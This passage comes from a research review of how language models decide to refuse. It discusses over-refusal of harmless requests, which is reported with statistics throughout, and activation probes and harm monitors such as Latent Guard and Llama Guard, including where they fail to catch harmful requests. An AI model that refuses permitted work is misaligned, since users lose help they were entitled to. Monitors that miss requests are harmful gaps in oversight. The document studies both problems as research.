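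This fits earlier findings that careless unlearning harms a model's general performance, and it doesn't depend on the content of the tied responses. The weak point is the map, which the researchers drew by projecting the model's internal activations for each prompt onto two dimensions with a method called UMAP, then interpolating between prompts. The projection determines which prompts are next to each other, which affects how smooth or jagged the surface looks, although the researchers point out that it doesn't change the height at each actual prompt. Unlearning also changes the activations, so the same prompts may have different neighbours before and after.

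The maps looked similar under several kinds of interpolation, but they all used the same projection, so its effect was not tested. One kind of interpolation produced negative heights in places, which is impossible for a squared number. Comparing each prompt's value before and after unlearning would avoid both problems.

### Grouping responses by meaning

Sorting responses into a few groups before looking for a boundary prevents ties between wordings. A fixed rule assigns every response to one of a few decisions, and each decision's region is the set of all prompts whose responses are assigned to that decision. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, call these "induced decision regions".

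In the earlier example, the 100 wordings of the refusal now count as one decision with a probability of 90%, so the prompt is clearly in the refusal region. With two groups of responses, the boundary is where each group has a probability of 50%. The share of sampled responses that fall in a group estimates its probability. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, however long the responses are.

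Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested whether one model was derived from another by using multiple-choice questions, with each answer option as a decision. They selected questions that the original model answered wrongly but consistently, and that unrelated models seldom answered the same way. On 40 such questions, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of it with further training gave the same answer 39 times, while an unrelated model matched Qwen's answer only 10 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false alarm rate of 1%. Models derived from one another therefore share many decision regions, much as a distilled student shares some of its teacher's. Because the test deliberately used questions far from the boundary, it doesn't show that the boundary stays in place.

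The boundary depends on the rule used to group responses as well as on the model. For example, a response that gives a warning and then half of the requested information may be an answer under one rule and a refusal under another, so the boundary will differ between the two rules.

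## The refusal boundary of language models

If we sort a language model's responses into answers and refusals, the model has a boundary much like a two-class classifier's. This refusal boundary separates the requests the model answers from those it declines.

A model can err at this boundary by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one because it resembles a harmful one. The second error is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the question contains the word "kill". Either error rate alone is a poor measure of a model's behaviour, since a model that refuses everything never answers a harmful request.

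Both rates depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, searched replies for a list of typical refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 contained harmful help. Most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

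A language model acting as judge can count too many replies as refusals. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human ones on 600 replies. The labels differed on 45 replies, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 32 of these as refusals when the human annotators did not.

### A direction and a threshold

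To study the boundary in representation space, researchers look for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The simplest method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both kinds of request and record its activations h(x) at one layer and one token.
2. Average the activations for the harmful requests (μ_H) and for the harmless ones (μ_N).
3. Take the direction from one average to the other, v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.
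4. Give each request the score s(x) = v·h(x), and choose a threshold τ above which a request counts as harmful.

Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have scores of 4.8 and −0.2, and the threshold halfway between them is 2.3. A request with activations (2, 2) has a score of 2.8, so it falls on the harmful side, 0.5 from the boundary. Many studies instead train a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns its direction and threshold from labelled activations.

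This is the boundary of the researchers' classifier. The model's refusal boundary consists of the requests it refuses half the time, and the calculation does not ensure that the two boundaries coincide. The model can therefore answer a request that is far on the harmful side of τ.

### Over-refused and harmful requests

Published results conflict on whether a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones it wrongly refuses. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate 100 malicious requests from 100 ordinary ones in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They applied the probes to 100 requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes classified these much like the malicious requests, and the researchers concluded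 that the models can't effectively tell the two kinds apart.

The test doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the probes' training data included no over-refused requests. Suppose ordinary requests have activations near (0, 0), malicious ones near (4, 0) and over-refused ones near (4, 3). A probe trained on only the ordinary and malicious requests uses just the first activation, which might indicate a sensitive topic. It therefore classifies every over-refused request as malicious, even though the second activation would separate the over-refused requests from the malicious ones perfectly.

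In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained a probe directly on this distinction, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. But they warn that the two kinds of request came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have learned the wording. This is likely, because the probe was already so accurate in the first layer, before the model had done much processing.

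Whether harmful and over-refused requests separate may also depend on the layer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B along their two main directions. The two groups looked distinct at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues summarised each probe's performance over all layers in one score, so they could have missed a layer where the groups separate.

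However, overlap in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, because the groups could still be separate in directions the plot leaves out. In a similar plot of Llama 3 8B's last layer by Zhang and colleagues, the two directions shown accounted for only 47% of the variation.

### Thresholds on new requests

A stricter test keeps the topic the same and changes only what the user wants done. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) did this with 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. A probe for a Llama model, with its threshold chosen on ordinary test collections, blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

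The scores could still contain information despite the failure, because a harmful request could score higher than its harmless partner. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. The ranking is right in both pairs, but no single threshold classifies all four requests correctly. A fixed threshold fails because the topic shifts both scores in a pair.

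*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar problem between two test collections. The study trained probes for four models on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe requests both contain alarming words. On held-out XSTest requests, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. This suggests that the activations held information beyond the choice of words.

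For three of the models, the probes lost much of that advantage on OR-Bench, where their AUROC was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests depends on the requests used to find it. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that good scores on familiar data can be misleading, because a direction may follow superficial features of the wording. It also finds that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions. A report that harmful and harmless requests are "linearly separable" is of little use unless it also describes the harmless requests, because harmful requests are much easier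 to separate from general instructions than from harmless questions about the same dangerous subject.

### One direction or several

Maskey and colleagues asked whether over-refusal has a direction of its own. They gave Llama 3.1 8B five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis, with texts that ranged from innocuous to harmful. Translating a sentence about a dangerous chemical counted as a harmless task, so they classed a refusal to do it as an error. They then calculated two directions at each layer:

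- for correct refusals, the average activations for refused harmful requests minus those for answered harmless requests;
- for over-refusals, the average activations for refused harmless requests minus those for answered harmless requests.

The direction for correct refusals was similar across tasks, and a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of task directions. The over-refusal direction varied more by task, and its average overlapped only partly with the direction for correct refusals. At layer 17, the cosine between the two was 0.41 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

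Over-refused requests lay close to answered requests for the same task instead of forming a separate group. On a scale from −1 to 1, separation peaked at 0.45 between tasks but reached only 0.17 between refused and answered requests within a task.

The evidence that refusal involves several directions is limited. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, though an appendix broadens the evidence somewhat with seven more tasks. The two definitions also cover different kinds of refusal and make different comparisons. The first compares groups that differ in both harmfulness and the model's response, while the second compares groups that differ only in the response. The two directions would therefore differ somewhat even if every refusal used the same internal signal.

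Correcting over-refusal can also weaken correct refusal. A task-specific correction reduced over-refusal from 55% to zero, but it also reduced correct refusals from 65% to 30%. A correction shared across all tasks did worse on both measures.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) finds that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. It also shows that changing a model's activations along one direction can affect another direction at right angles to it, because later layers may combine the two. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't prove that two directions are independent.

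### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model could answer a harmful request because its activations do not mark the request as harmful, or because they do but this does not lead to a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argued that the second case is common. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed text that chat software adds before the reply. Activations at the first position grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the second grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

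The post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes an experiment that tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects by adding a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

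The directions therefore have different effects. It is less certain that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a typical refusal word. A reader of the post pointed out that saying "No" differs from declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the direction may just make refusal words more likely.

Mishra and colleagues checked the separation on 15 models by looking at requests that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let p_AB be the probability that A's harm score is higher for a request that only A refused than for one that only B refused. Their measure is

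Π = p_AB + p_BA − 1.

If both scores depend on the request in the same way, a p_AB of 0.7 implies a p_BA of 0.3, and Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, both probabilities exceed 0.5 and Π is positive. The typical value of Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Using each model's own probability of opening with a refusal word as the score gave 0.45. This is good evidence that the earlier score depends mainly on the request and the later one largely on the model's decision.

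A separate harm signal would be useful for monitoring a model if it caught requests that the model wrongly answers. Zhao and colleagues proposed a detector called Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and reported that it matched or beat Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 reworded requests. For each model, they set the threshold so that a detector flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

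| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.75 | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

Using the signal at the end of the request, where it is mostly independent of the model's decision, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the model itself refused. A probe trained on 4,000 examples did about as well as both the model's refusals and a classifier that used a general-purpose summary of the text. The probe clearly beat that text classifier only on requests presented with persuasive arguments.

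The signal just before the reply caught more, but it mostly reflects the model's own decision, so it would help little with a harmful request that the model would readily answer. Much of the signal's advantage also came from replies that the phrase list had wrongly counted as answers.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied how refusal relates to moral judgement, which is broader than harm. At the token where the reply begins, the cosine between the refusal and moral-judgement directions was 0.10 in OLMo 3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen 2.5. These values are low for that position, where activations vary in so few dimensions that chance alone can produce a cosine above 0.4. The Qwen result, however, depends on how the activations are scaled. Experiments on OLMo 3 with 42 pairs of requests suggest that its refusals depend on harm but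 not on wider moral content. Llama's refusals seemed to depend on both.

*HARC*, a fine-tuning method from July 2026, aims to close the gap between recognising harmful requests and refusing them. *HARC* reports that training the harmfulness and refusal directions to act together improves safety without loss of general ability.

### Low-resource languages

The gap is widest in languages with little text on the web. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that one multilingual model detected harm in its middle layers in both English and several Indian languages. The activation change that accompanied a refusal came mostly in later layers and was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This could explain how a model can detect harm in every language but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

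In June 2026, Aziz and colleagues measured how refusal rates varied across 23 languages in three models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. In those six, Gemma 2 9B refused 70.3%, Llama 3.1 8B 32.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B 28.8%.

A harmfulness direction calculated from ten high-resource languages also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse, and a threshold chosen for English would be too high for Khmer.

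The test was easy because the harmless requests were general instructions rather than questions that only sound dangerous. Part of the separation could therefore reflect differences in topic.

To repair the gap without retraining, Aziz and colleagues fitted a small classifier to the activations and set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Their method strengthens the harm signal when the classifier marks a request as harmful and suppresses it otherwise. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%.

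The remaining errors were closer to the classifier's threshold than the successes were. The table gives the average distance of each group of requests from the threshold. The scale differs between models, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still answered | Harmless, still answered | Harmless, newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.526 | 0.342 |
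| Gemma | 0.551 | 0.276 | 1.120 | 0.353 |
| Llama | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.703 | 0.419 |

As with misclassified images, the errors are concentrated near the boundary, so a better threshold could prevent some errors of both kinds.

A more accurate classifier could not have prevented most of Qwen's remaining failures to refuse harmful requests, because the classifier had already correctly marked 68% of those requests as harmful, compared with 50% for Llama and 6% for Gemma. In Amharic, the classifier recognised 83.6% of harmful requests. For more than half of all harmful requests in Amharic, the classifier recognised the request and the method strengthened the signal, but Qwen still did not refuse.

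These are the clearest cases in which a readable signal does not determine the output. But not all of them are harmful answers, because the judge had to count a garbled or irrelevant reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined. A small model writing in Amharic may well produce such replies.

### Training on paired prompts

Another repair moves the model's own boundary through training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would refuse to write political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training Qwen3 8B on refusals alone raised its refusal of manipulative political requests from 9.5% to 84.8% and cut unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the 250 safe requests in XSTest, up from 2%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from refusing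 almost anything that sounded sensitive.

To locate the boundary more precisely, the researchers generated pairs of prompts on the same subject that differ in what the user wants. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in implementing the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the other is a request to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

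They added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data. Training keeps the model's output probabilities on these prompts close to those of its original version, a form of knowledge distillation with the original version as the teacher. The test used 1,539 new pairs. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused before and after the addition, and includes a later check on a second model.

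| Model and length of training | Harmless, before | Harmless, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 4 passes | 32.9 | 4.2 | 91.9 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, 12 passes | 53.0 | 4.6 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, 12 passes | 82.0 | 28.7 | 85.3 | 81.0 |

In the first row, the model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Whether this is better overall depends on how common each kind of request is and how much damage a harmful answer does. The increase in missed refusals appears in all three rows, but it is small enough that chance could have affected its size, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed differed by up to 3.1 percentage points on that measure. The drop in wrong refusals is far too large for chance to explain.

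The effect is also local, and it did not reduce refusal of safe XSTest requests in the two 12-pass comparisons. The refusal rate stayed at 13.2% for Qwen and rose from 18.0% to 19.2% for DeepSeek. In a separate comparison, however, replacing answers from another source with the model's own checked answers lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%.

Because López-Ávila and colleagues added only the harmless half of each pair, the comparison doesn't show that pairing itself matters. The same number of unpaired factual questions about politics might have worked as well. Developers of guard models, which screen requests for another model, use pairs too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one. Both prompts go into either the training set or the test set, so neither half of a test pair appears in training.

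The labels also limit what training on pairs can achieve. The argument against the Border Force would be ordinary political speech in many settings, and López-Ávila and colleagues say that whoever deploys the model chooses where to draw the line between persuasion and information. Generated prompts can also contain mistakes. One of their published harmless examples asks about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never took place. The test checks only whether the model refused, so a model that answers without correcting the error still passes.
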